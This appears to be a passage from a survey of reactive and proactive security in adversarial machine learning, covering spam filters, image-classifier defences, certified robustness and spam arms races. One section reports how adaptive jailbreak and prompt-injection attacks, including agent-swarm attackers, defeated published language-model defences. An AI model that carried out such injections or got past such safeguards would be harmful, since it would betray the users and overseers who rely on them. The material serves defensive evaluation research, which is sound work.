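2. The attacker, who can see the division, chooses a path.
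3. The defender learns which path she took and the attack surface of each edge on it.
4. The attacker pays the cost and collects the payoff.

At the start, the defender doesn't know which edges exist and can spend money only on edges that someone has already attacked. The defender never learns the rewards.

Let n(e) be the number of past attacks that used edge e, and let β be a number between 0 and 1. The defender gives each known edge a share of the budget proportional to

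(1/β)<sup>n(e)/w(e)</sup>

With β = 0.5 and an attack surface of 1, each attack on an edge doubles its weight. Suppose there are two such edges, A and B, the budget is 1, and the attacker attacks A, then B, then A again.

| Round | Budget on A | Budget on B | Attack | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | A | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | | |

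B had no protection when the attacker first used it, because the whole budget was on A. Against a reactive defender, the first attack through any edge is free. Over the three rounds, the attacker pays 0.5. From the beginning, a defender could instead have split the budget evenly, which would have made her pay 1.5, or put it all on A, which would have made her pay 2.

Barth and colleagues compare their defender with one who uses the same rule but knows all the edges from the start. Not knowing them adds at most B times the average of 1/w(e) to the attacker's total profit, however long the game lasts. In the example, this limit is 1. The informed defender still doesn't know which edges the attacker wants and at first spreads the budget thinly over all of them, so her first attack through each edge costs her little against that defender too.

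The value of β sets how strongly the defender reacts. If β is close to 0 and the attack surfaces are equal, nearly the whole budget goes to the most-attacked edge, which is follow-the-leader, the rule that a spammer with a running tally could exploit. If β is close to 1, the budget hardly moves. Barth and colleagues let β rise over time, so each later attack shifts less money. With two known edges, β is about 0.6 after two rounds and 0.9 after a hundred.

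They also advise managers not to overreact to the latest attack, and to discount older attacks exponentially. But the rule they analysed gives old and new attacks equal weight, so the attack sequence A, A, B leads to the same budget as A, B, A.

### What the theorems guarantee

Barth and colleagues compare their reactive defender with the best fixed proactive defence, a single division of the budget chosen with complete knowledge of the system and kept for the whole game. Their theorems hold for every fixed division, including the one that looks best in hindsight.

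The first theorem concerns profit, which is payoff minus cost. For any sequence of attacks over T rounds, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds her average profit against any fixed defence by at most

B √(ln |E| / 2T) + B(ln |E| + m)/T

where |E| is the number of edges and m is the average of 1/w(e). (The proof needs units in which every attack surface is at least 1.) This is a bound on the defender's average regret. With two edges of attack surface 1 and a budget of 1, it is 0.90 after 3 rounds, 0.08 after 100 and 0.006 after 10,000. In the three rounds above, the actual average regret was 0.5.

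The other theorem concerns the return on attack. For any ε > 0, the attacker's return against the reactive defender is at most 1 + ε times her return against the best fixed defence, provided that

T ≥ (13/√2 × (1 + 1/ε) × W)<sup>2</sup> × ln |E|

where W is the total attack surface of the edges that lead in from outside. In the two-edge example, the proof needs about 940 rounds to bring the return within a factor of two, and about 28,000 to bring it within 10%. The rule may do well much sooner, but nobody has proved it.

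In the paper's introduction, the number of rounds grows with 1/ε, but the theorem implies that it grows with 1/ε<sup>2</sup>. An appendix supports the larger figure with an example in which the attacker tosses a coin to choose between two edges, so the defender cannot predict the next attack from past ones. By chance, the attacker will still use one edge more often, by a margin of around √T, and a fixed defence that happened to favour that edge would have cost her slightly more. No reactive rule can close this gap in a number of rounds that grows more slowly than 1/ε<sup>2</sup>.

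Ordinary regret ignores how the adversary would have responded to the fixed strategy, but this matters less here because the theorem covers every fixed defence, including the one that minimises the attacker's highest possible return. In the web-server example, that defence holds her return to 1 whatever she does. With ε = 0.1, a reactive defender will therefore hold it to 1.1 after enough rounds, even against an attacker who plans around the defender's rule.

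A more serious limit is that the result only covers a fixed proactive defence. A designer who simulates new attacks every month and revises the defence is proactive, but that defence isn't fixed. Barth and colleagues state that their results stay qualitatively the same if the proactive defender reallocates the budget a set number of times, though they omit the proof for lack of space. Monthly revisions have no set number, so this extension doesn't cover them. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) cites the result as showing that reactive systems do as well as proactive ones when the defender has no prior information about adversaries, which is broader than what Barth and colleagues proved.

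### When reacting does better

A planner with the wrong idea of what attackers want can do much worse than a defender who waits to see what they attack. Barth and colleagues describe a system with eight targets that are equally hard to defend. One is worth 8 to the attacker and the rest are worth nothing, but the defender doesn't know which one. A planner can only spread the budget evenly, so the attacker's return is eight times what it would be if the planner knew. A reactive defender loses the first round and then moves the whole budget to the valuable target.

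In another example, a company has a satellite office worth 1 to the attacker and a headquarters worth 10, with equal attack surfaces and a defense budget of 9. If the planner assumes the attacker wants the highest profit, the best plan is to spend all 9 on the headquarters, which leaves her a profit of 1 at either site. If she instead wants the highest return on her costs, this plan fails badly, because the satellite office is free to attack. Dividing the budget between the office and the headquarters in the ratio 1 to 10 would have held her return to about 1.2 at both. The reactive defender uses the same rule in either case, so it doesn't have to guess the attacker's goal.

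Attackers can also be badly informed. A software company may divide its effort equally among five equally serious flaws in its product when attackers know about only one. Reacting to attacks would save the effort spent on the other four, at least until attackers discover them.

These examples show the harm a mistaken plan can do, but not how often planners are mistaken. Katz and Livshits (2016), in *Toward an Evidence-based Design for Reactive Security Policies and Mechanisms*, observed that attackers drop old methods for more profitable ones, but defenders rarely retire the old defences, which go on producing false alarms. In simulations with real signatures from Snort, an intrusion-detection program, they switched off a signature when there was no evidence that anyone was using the attack it detected. This cut the false-positive rate by about 20%, or some 9.2 million false alarms over roughly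 nine years of records, but it also let a moderate number of attacks go undetected. When they simulated attacks that came back once their signature was off, the system could respond in time to prevent mass exploitation.

### Whether the conditions hold for learning systems

Barth and colleagues say their result requires that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move the budget without penalty. Their model also assumes that the defender observes every attack and that the attacker's cost rises in proportion to the money the defender spends against her.

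A spam filter easily meets the condition about catastrophe, because one missed message wastes only a few seconds of somebody's time. A login system that stores fingerprints doesn't meet it, because a thief needs to copy the prints only once and people can't change them afterwards. The reactive rule spends nothing on an edge before the first attack, so it would leave the prints unprotected against that attack. Barth and colleagues accept this limit, and recommend reacting only in those parts of an organisation that can bear losses and freely reallocate their budget. A mail provider could react to spam and still protect its users' passwords in advance.

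Staff time is fairly easy to reassign, since the provider's analysts can work on text spam in the morning and image spam in the afternoon. Equipment is harder to repurpose. A company that has fitted its fingerprint readers with sensors for live fingers can't turn those sensors into something else when attackers change their methods. Retraining a filter is quick, but it isn't a simple transfer of budget. In the earlier example, it also led the filter to block an honest message. Attack graphs don't include honest users, so the theorems leave out the harm a reaction does to them.

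The assumption that the defender sees each attack holds only partly for spam. Suppose users report text spam but rarely report picture spam. The provider will move its budget towards text with every report, and picture spam will remain almost free to send. The defender cannot react to an attack that nobody notices, such as template poisoning that stops after five fake faces.

Of the model's assumptions, the one about costs fits filters worst. Barth and colleagues defend it by arguing that, although each patch raises the attacker's costs in a sudden step, many small steps together look like a slope to a manager. A single feature in a spam filter is one such step, but the feature that caught "che4p" hardly raised the spammer's costs, because she could switch to "che.ap". The model also assumes that the attacker incurs a cost every time she uses an edge, whereas a spammer only has to discover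 a spelling once and can then send it a million times.

The result also depends on what counts as an edge. If every new spelling is a separate edge, as it is for a designer who reacts with a signature for each message, a spammer who invents a spelling for each campaign always attacks where the defender has spent nothing, so she never pays. The theorem about returns gives the defender no useful guarantee here, because W grows with each new spelling and the required number of rounds grows faster than the number played. If respelling in general is one edge, as it is for a designer who looks for the general trick, the defender can learn to spend money on it.

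### Preparing a classifier to react

Sethi and colleagues define proactive security as making an attack take longer, and reactive security as making detection and repair faster. In the earlier formula L/(L + A), proactive security increases A and reactive security reduces L. The formula treats the two times as independent, but Sethi and colleagues argue that a classifier that is hard to evade can also be hard to repair.

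Suppose inputs have two yes-or-no features, and legitimate inputs have both while malicious ones have neither. A strict classifier accepts only inputs with both features. It is harder to evade, but any attack that gets through has the same features as legitimate data, so retraining on these features can't separate the two. A looser classifier checks only the first feature. The adversary can get past it with that feature alone, and the designer can then use the second feature to catch her. Probing won't show her that the second feature matters, because the classifier accepts inputs with or without it.

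With ten such features, a random probe has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting past the strict classifier and a 1 in 2 chance of getting past the looser one. But evading the strict classifier shows an adversary exactly what legitimate data look like, while evading the looser one still leaves 512 possibilities.

Their experiments showed the same trade-off. On artificial data with ten features, 4% of simulated attacks evaded a strict classifier and 99% evaded an ordinary one, but a measure of how closely the attacks resembled legitimate data was 0.67 for the strict classifier and 0.10 for the ordinary one. Many designers would accept that trade-off. It was less favorable on recordings of mouse movements, which the classifier used to tell people from bots, because 88% of attacks still evaded the strict classifier, compared with 99% for the ordinary one.

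Sethi and Kantardzic turned the idea into a system called Predict-Detect. The designer ranks the features by how informative they are and assigns them alternately to two models. The first model makes all the decisions, while the second is kept hidden and used only to check for disagreement with the first. For example, a mail provider might filter messages by their words and keep a hidden model that looks at how they were sent. A spammer who has learned to word her messages to get past the filter will probably not have changed how she sends them, so the two models will start to give different answers.

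The system keeps a running average of this disagreement. Let x<sub>t</sub> be 1 if the models disagree on input t and 0 if they agree. Then

D<sub>t</sub> = λD<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − λ)x<sub>t</sub>, with λ = (N − 1)/N

where N sets how long the average remembers. The system raises an alarm when D<sub>t</sub> is more than three standard deviations from its normal level. As an invented example, suppose that N is 500, the models normally disagree on 5% of mail with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a campaign raises disagreement to 30%. The average will pass the 8% alarm level after about 64 messages. Only then do people label a batch of mail. If the filter's accuracy has really fallen, the designer retrains both models on the batch.

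Sethi and Kantardzic tested this in 2018 on streams of 100,000 inputs, half of them malicious, with five rounds of attack and repair. The simulated adversary probed the deployed model, discarded low-confidence attacks, and used the rest. The researchers compared the system with a model that nobody updated and with one for which people labelled every input.

| Data | Accuracy, never updated | Accuracy, every input labelled | Accuracy, Predict-Detect | Inputs labelled for Predict-Detect |
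|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 55.1% | 94.8% | 90.5% | 5% |
| Mouse movements | 54.8% | 97.6% | 96.8% | 5% |
| Phishing pages | 50.7% | 95.7% | 94.7% | 5% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 52.9% | 95.0% | 93.5% | 5% |

In these runs, the designer split the features again after each attack. Keeping the original split instead lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average and caused extra false alarms on three of the four data sets. But keeping it has an advantage that this test could not measure, because the simulated adversary started from scratch each time. Each new split exposes some of the hidden features, and a patient adversary could combine what she learned over several rounds.

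Real attacks are usually a small share of the traffic, so a random batch of labels contains few of them. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore drew up to half of each batch from inputs on which the models disagreed. They tested this on artificial data with 10% malicious inputs, with people labelling a tenth of the inputs collected after an alarm. The malicious share of the labelled batch rose from 10% to 43%. The F-measure, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, rose from 0.72 to 0.86.

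To get these benefits, the designer has to leave useful information out of the deployed model. In the related tests by Sethi and colleagues, removing half the features from that model lowered its accuracy by up to 5 percentage points before any attack. The hidden features were not always safe either, since attacks aimed at the deployed model also succeeded against a model trained on the hidden features 32% of the time on the digit data and about two-thirds of the time on the artificial and mouse-movement data.

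The simulated adversary also knew less than many real ones would. She learned only by probing the deployed model, and probing can't show that a feature matters if the model ignores it. A spammer who trains a surrogate classifier on every feature she can think of may learn that sending habits matter. She could then imitate those too, and the models' predictions would still agree.

An adversary can also set off the alarm on purpose. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection Under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, a later paper, considers an attacker who injects false data that imitate drift. Someone could trigger Predict-Detect's alarm by sending harmless messages on which the two models disagree. The system checks accuracy before it retrains, so these messages might not damage the filter, but people would have to label a batch of mail after every false alarm.

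## Testing a defence against attacks designed for it

Researchers often test a proposed defence by attacking an unprotected model, adding the defence, and running the same attack again. The defence seems to work if the attack now fails, but the test leaves out the next step of the proactive cycle, in which the adversary responds to the defence.

The word-weighing filter had a feature for words that mix letters and digits. This feature would have passed a test on spellings like "che4p", but "che.ap" got past it.

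### The order of moves

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an adversary constructs after every detail of the defence is fixed. The adversary may use any knowledge of the defence, within the limits of the adversary model.

Let s(a, d) be the share of inputs on which attack a succeeds against defence d. In a static test, the researcher picks an attack a<sub>0</sub> without regard to the defence and reports s(a<sub>0</sub>, d). In an adaptive test, the defence comes first and the attacker looks for

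max<sub>a ∈ A</sub> s(a, d)

where A is the set of attacks that the adversary model allows. If a<sub>0</sub> is in A, this maximum is at least s(a<sub>0</sub>, d), so a static test can overrate a defence but never underrate it. An adaptive test can overrate it too, because nobody can try every attack in A.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a defence that trains a network to put altered images into an extra class of their own. Using handwritten digits, they first attacked the original network, as an adversary unaware of the defence would, and the defended network detected 98.5% of the altered images. They then ran the same attack algorithm on the defended network itself, and it succeeded every time. On average, it had to change the images only 10% more than it did against the unprotected network.

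Athalye and colleagues add two rules for reporting such tests. The attacker should be able to choose the best attack for each input. If two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the images, its accuracy is 50% under either attack but 0% against someone who uses both. If the designer changes the defence after the test, the attacker must be allowed to attack the new version, just as a learner that has been tuned on its test data needs new test data.

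### Image classifiers from 2017 to 2020

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. By 2017, attempts to classify such images correctly had gone so badly that several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these detectors, from seven papers, and evaded all ten. Six did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against attacks that didn't take the detector into account. Against attacks designed to evade the detector, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

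Carlini and Wagner also found that the obvious way to set up an adaptive attack often made a detector look much stronger than it was. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that several combinations of detectors were not much harder to defeat than the individual detectors.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a mathematical proof. Most attacks on images follow the gradient of the model's error. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they removed this gradient, randomised it or made it numerically unstable, but left the model's mistakes in place. An attacker can get around this by replacing the component that obscures the gradient with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over the randomness.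 Athalye and colleagues used such methods to break six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

One of the broken defences re-encoded each pixel in coarse steps and added adversarial training. Its inventors reported 80% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy with the same limit on how much the attacker could change each image, so adding the encoding had made the model less accurate under attack. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. The strongest attack its inventors tried left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0%. The two defences whose claims survived had made modest claims, and both used forms of adversarial training.

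Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as random guessing that finds errors a gradient attack misses. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases, so a defence can show none of them and still depend on obfuscation.

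Adaptive testing spread quickly after 2017. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost no new defences had faced an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined from three major conferences, although almost all had already been tested adaptively. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

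One of the thirteen defences made the network's output jump at tiny changes to the input, so that its gradients were useless to an attacker. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the general slope from 20,000 random variations of each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Another defence rejected images whose classification was unusually sensitive to random noise, and had a reported detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues produced altered images whose scores resembled those of ordinary images, even under noise, and the detection rate fell to 0%.

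These attacks were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. No single method would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the thirteen failures can't be used to estimate how often published defences fail. Carlini co-wrote all three studies, so they are less independent than they look. But Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the inventors of every defence, and every group accepted that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

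### Defences of language models

Language models face two related threats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, and the model may carry them out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that researchers were testing defences against fixed lists of old attacks or generic automated ones, as many had done earlier with image models.

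The twelve defences tested were of four kinds. Prompting defences add instructions or repeat the user's request. Training defences teach the model to resist known attacks. Filters use a separate model to screen the main model's inputs or outputs. Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate.

Most of the twelve defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains models to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks, the new rate was 100%.

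Nasr and colleagues compared a fixed attack with an adaptive search on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model acts as an assistant with tools for jobs such as sending email. They also measured how many of the benchmark's ordinary tasks the model could still do.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks done, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
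|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

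On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time with or without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The adaptive search showed that some defences helped this model noticeably. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard was the most resistant defence, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the model completed by about half.

The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times, because those actions must then come from the material it read. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search for attacks that used no information about this check succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used the defence's design succeeded 95%.

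Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since many of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual attempts by people failed, and fewer than 3% of submissions got past MELON, for example, on any model. That low rate is little reassurance to a designer whose system faces many attackers, because one who succeeds can tell the others.

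Later results mostly agree. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study in which Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences against prompt injection with success rates above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign let through few static attacks but up to 50% of adaptive ones. The adaptive figure comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so it overstates the average risk.

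*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence, with stronger models and a stronger attacker. It reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks from a public competition for human testers succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But these attacks were reused from the competition, so for the newest models this was closer to a static test.

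Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an attacker from teams of AI agents that search for attacks in parallel and share notes. In each of 100 invented scenarios, it tried to make a model take one specific action unrelated to the user's request. It could reliably trick even models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks, and every target became much less resistant as the attacker became more capable. A model's robustness score can therefore become outdated when better attackers appear, even if the model hasn't changed.

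The planted instructions mostly requested harmless actions, because Kurakin and colleagues wanted to measure whether a model ignores such instructions separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might follow a harmless instruction but refuse a harmful one, so the success rates don't measure how often real attacks would do damage. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. They also switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models.

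### Ending the race by proof

Some designers try to prove that no attack of a certain kind can work, so that they don't have to respond to each new one. A defence with such a proof is called certified. It guarantees that no change from a stated set will alter the model's answer for a given input.

Such a proof takes one line for the word-weighing filter. "Cheap pills" scores 2.5, and changing a single word lowers the score by at most 2.0, so the filter will still block the message, which is therefore certified for one changed word. It is not certified for two, because two changes can lower the score by 3.8, which is enough to get the message delivered.

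Deep networks are too complicated for this calculation, and a common alternative is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most frequent answer. A small change to the input barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the certified radius as

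r = (σ/2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>1</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>2</sub>))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p<sub>1</sub> is a lower bound on the leading class's share of the votes, and p<sub>2</sub> is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.64, and with 99% to 1% it is 1.16. More noise increases the radius for a given vote, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, so the vote becomes closer. The guarantee is itself statistical, because p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are estimates from a sample of noisy copies.

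Many works, including *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. This share drops quickly as r grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier methods on CIFAR-10. The best of them certified 69.8% of the photographs at a radius of 0.5, 59.4% at 1.0 and 29.2% at 3.0, whereas an ordinary network classifies about 95% correctly when nobody attacks it. The radius here is the sum of the changes to all colour values. If these values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 allows a change of half the range in one colour of one pixel, or far smaller changes spread over many pixels. The same paper claims that its own method has higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and runs nearly ten times as fast.

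Certified robustness is usually lower than the robustness measured by running an attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certified between 59.4% and 81.7% of inputs in four tests, while the same systems withstood a fixed attack on 91.4% to 100%. Part of the gap arises because the certified figure counts ordinary mistakes and refusals to answer as failures, while the other figure covers only inputs the system classified correctly before the attack. Part of the remaining gap arises because the proof is conservative, and part may come from attacks that nobody tried.

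The main objection to certified defences is that adversaries can make changes outside the certified set. A filter certified against fifty changed words would still have failed when spammers moved their text into pictures. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that resistance to small changes is not sufficient for security, but they regard it as necessary, because an adversary who can make any change can also make a small one. They add that if researchers can't solve a narrow, precisely stated problem, they have little hope of solving the broader one.

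This reply justifies the research more than it justifies relying on a certificate. How much a certificate protects a real system depends on what limits the adversary there. If something outside the model keeps her within the certified set, the proof covers every attack she can make, but nothing limits the adversary of an ordinary spam filter in this way.

### Whether the problem is getting harder

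Rando and colleagues argue that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than they were for image classifiers. An image has a correct label, and researchers could limit how far an attacker may change it, but there is no formal definition of harmful text. Any text might produce a harmful answer, so there is no obvious set of inputs to certify a defence against. Text also consists of separate words, so an attacker can't follow a gradient smoothly as with pixels, and people have often found better attacks than automated methods have.

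Evaluation is also harder because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge can be wrong or open to attack. Developers also update their models without notice, so another group may be unable to repeat a test.

Nasr and colleagues found that an automated attacker sometimes raised its score by exploiting the scoring method without defeating the defence, so they checked all successful attacks by hand. Kurakin and colleagues report that almost nobody can rerun published adaptive attackers on new models, because most research groups withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. The one reproducible attacker they found had little success even against older models, so a designer would learn very little from testing a defence against it alone.

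The argument about definitions is weaker for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's goal in a prompt injection is often clear, such as getting the model to send an email. Kurakin and colleagues could therefore score attacks with a fixed rule that checked whether the model took the specified action with the right details. Their results also suggest that automated attackers may catch up with people, which would remove one of the obstacles.

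Rando and colleagues discuss the view that the problem only looks harder because researchers have stopped simplifying it. The history of spam partly supports this view. Spammers could always change as many words as they liked, so filter designers faced an unlimited set of attacks long before language models. But filter designers could usually agree on whether a message was spam, while jailbreak researchers often can't agree on what counts as harmful.

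Rando and colleagues say that models' resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved, though they accept that newer models may be harder to break with average attacks. The findings of Kurakin and colleagues fit this distinction, since models that resisted nearly all the older attacks still failed against a stronger attacker.

### Limits enforced outside the model

Designers can also limit what the model can do, instead of trying to guarantee its behaviour. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare systems in which separate software checks each action against a policy, whatever the model has read. One of them, CaMeL, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no injection covered by its adversary model succeeded. Nasr and colleagues left such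 designs out of their tests because the plan of action doesn't depend on the attacker's text, so most of their attacks would fail. They also noted that these designs suit only a limited range of tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the reported success of these systems comes from tests against fixed attacks, as it did for the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. When Narisetty and colleagues tested one of the systems, Progent, it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack they designed against it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But they tried only one adaptive attack, on one small model, and a stronger one probably exists, since theirs did worse than the fixed attacks.

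*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test, with nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks by an automated attacker that learned from its failures. The attacker tried to extract secrets that the model had been given. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each answer before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Checking for a known secret is much easier than recognising harmful text in general, so this result is weak evidence about jailbreak defences.

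## How contests over spam and malware have gone

Researchers made nearly all the attacks described so far. Spammers and malware writers also change their methods to get past filters, and collections of what they sent make it possible to compare real contests with the four stages of the reactive cycle.

### Image spam

Roli and colleagues use image spam as their example of a reactive arms race. Spammers moved from text to attached pictures in 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, or in 2006, according to the chapter on support vector machines by Biggio and colleagues. The volume of image spam became massive in 2006 and 2007.

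Designers responded with signatures that matched known spam images and with optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts an image's text so that an ordinary filter can analyze it. It is uncertain which came first, because Roli and colleagues mention signatures first, whereas the chapter by Biggio and colleagues puts OCR first.

Spammers soon added random noise to their pictures, which worked against both defences. Signatures no longer matched because every copy was slightly different, and OCR failed on speckled letters that people could still read. *The game goes on*, a 2006 Virus Bulletin conference talk, already described filters that failed against messages placed entirely in randomised images.

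Designers then trained classifiers on visual features that distinguish spam images from the photographs and plots people usually attach. These classifiers don't rely on the text, so garbling the letters is not enough to evade them.

| Move | Made by | Stages of the reactive cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Put the sales pitch in a picture | Spammers | 1 and 2 |
| Block known pictures and extract text from others | Designers | 3 and 4 |
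| Add random noise to the pictures | Spammers | 1 and 2 |
| Classify pictures by how they look | Designers | 3 and 4 |

The moves alternate as they do in the cycle, but the accounts describe only attacks and countermeasures, which are stages 2 and 4. They don't show whether spammers studied the filters before adding noise. Spammers may instead have tried several tricks and kept the one that sold most. Roli and colleagues chose this story to illustrate the cycle, so it is weak evidence that other contests follow the same pattern.

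Image spam later declined, though according to both accounts, the cause is debatable. The countermeasures may have deterred spammers, or images may have taken too much time to generate and too much bandwidth to send. Both explanations could be true. If a text message takes up 5 kilobytes and an image 50, ten million messages need 50 gigabytes as text and 500 as images. A spammer might pay for the extra bandwidth while images get through and text doesn't, but not once filters catch both.

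Biggio and colleagues suggest that spammers could next have imitated the visual features of legitimate pictures. This would have required more colours and elements, and therefore larger files. Unlike a new spelling, a larger file takes more resources to send every time. This made visual features a good choice, even if spammers could have evaded them.

The decline in image spam does not show that the designers won, because spammers could go back to text or try something else without sending less spam or making less profit. The decline also left the visual classifiers largely untested, because spammers seem to have given up on images before seriously trying to imitate legitimate ones.

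### Which spam tricks died out

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) tracked hundreds of spammers' tricks using SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that runs many separate tests on each message. They recorded how often spam triggered each test from month to month, in a collection that averaged 38,889 spam emails a month. Irwin and Friedman report in *Spam Construction Trends* that 236 of the 495 tests (48%) matched tricks that died out, 64 (13%) matched tricks that persisted, and 195 (39%) had a mixed or highly variable history.

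Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 spam emails that reached mail servers in South Africa between July 2003 and August 2007. They classed 51% of the tests as extinct, 31% as persistent and 18% as mixed. The extinct share is close to Pu and Webb's, but this means little because the two studies sorted the tests differently. Pu and Webb had not published their sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman invented their own, which counts a test as extinct even if it never appeared.

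The smaller collection also makes rare tricks look extinct. Irwin and Friedman had about 3,385 messages a month, and under their rule a test that matched nothing in the final month could not count as persistent. A trick that spammers steadily used in one message out of 10,000 would be missing from about 71% of months in a collection of that size, compared with about 2% in Pu and Webb's collection.

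Tricks that spammers kept using after filters could catch them are harder to reconcile with the reactive cycle, in which the adversary changes her attack once the designer has responded to it. SpamAssassin's tests are public, so a spammer can look up what they match. Yet jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) argued that some very successful rules keep working long after they are published. Its example was a rule that recognises a particular format of the string separating the parts of an email. In a collection of mail from January 2004 to May 2005, the rule matched 17.5% of the spam and no legitimate messages.

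This rule is an example selected to support the post's point, so it does not show how common such rules are. The spammer may keep sending the string because her mailing program writes it, and she either doesn't know that it identifies her messages as spam or can't change the program. She may also earn enough from people whose mail provider uses a different filter to leave the string in.

Neither study can separate adversarial change from drift. Their data contain spam but no record of when each filter began to look for a trick. A trick may disappear because filters caught it, because the only spammer who used it retired, or because a new version of a mailing program no longer leaves the same trace. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, analysed 5.1 million spam emails from 1998 to 2013 and connected the continual changes with an arms race. A longer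 series has the same gap if it contains only spam. A better test would compare how often spammers used a trick before and after filters began to look for it, and do the same for similar tricks that filters ignored.

### How malware detectors age

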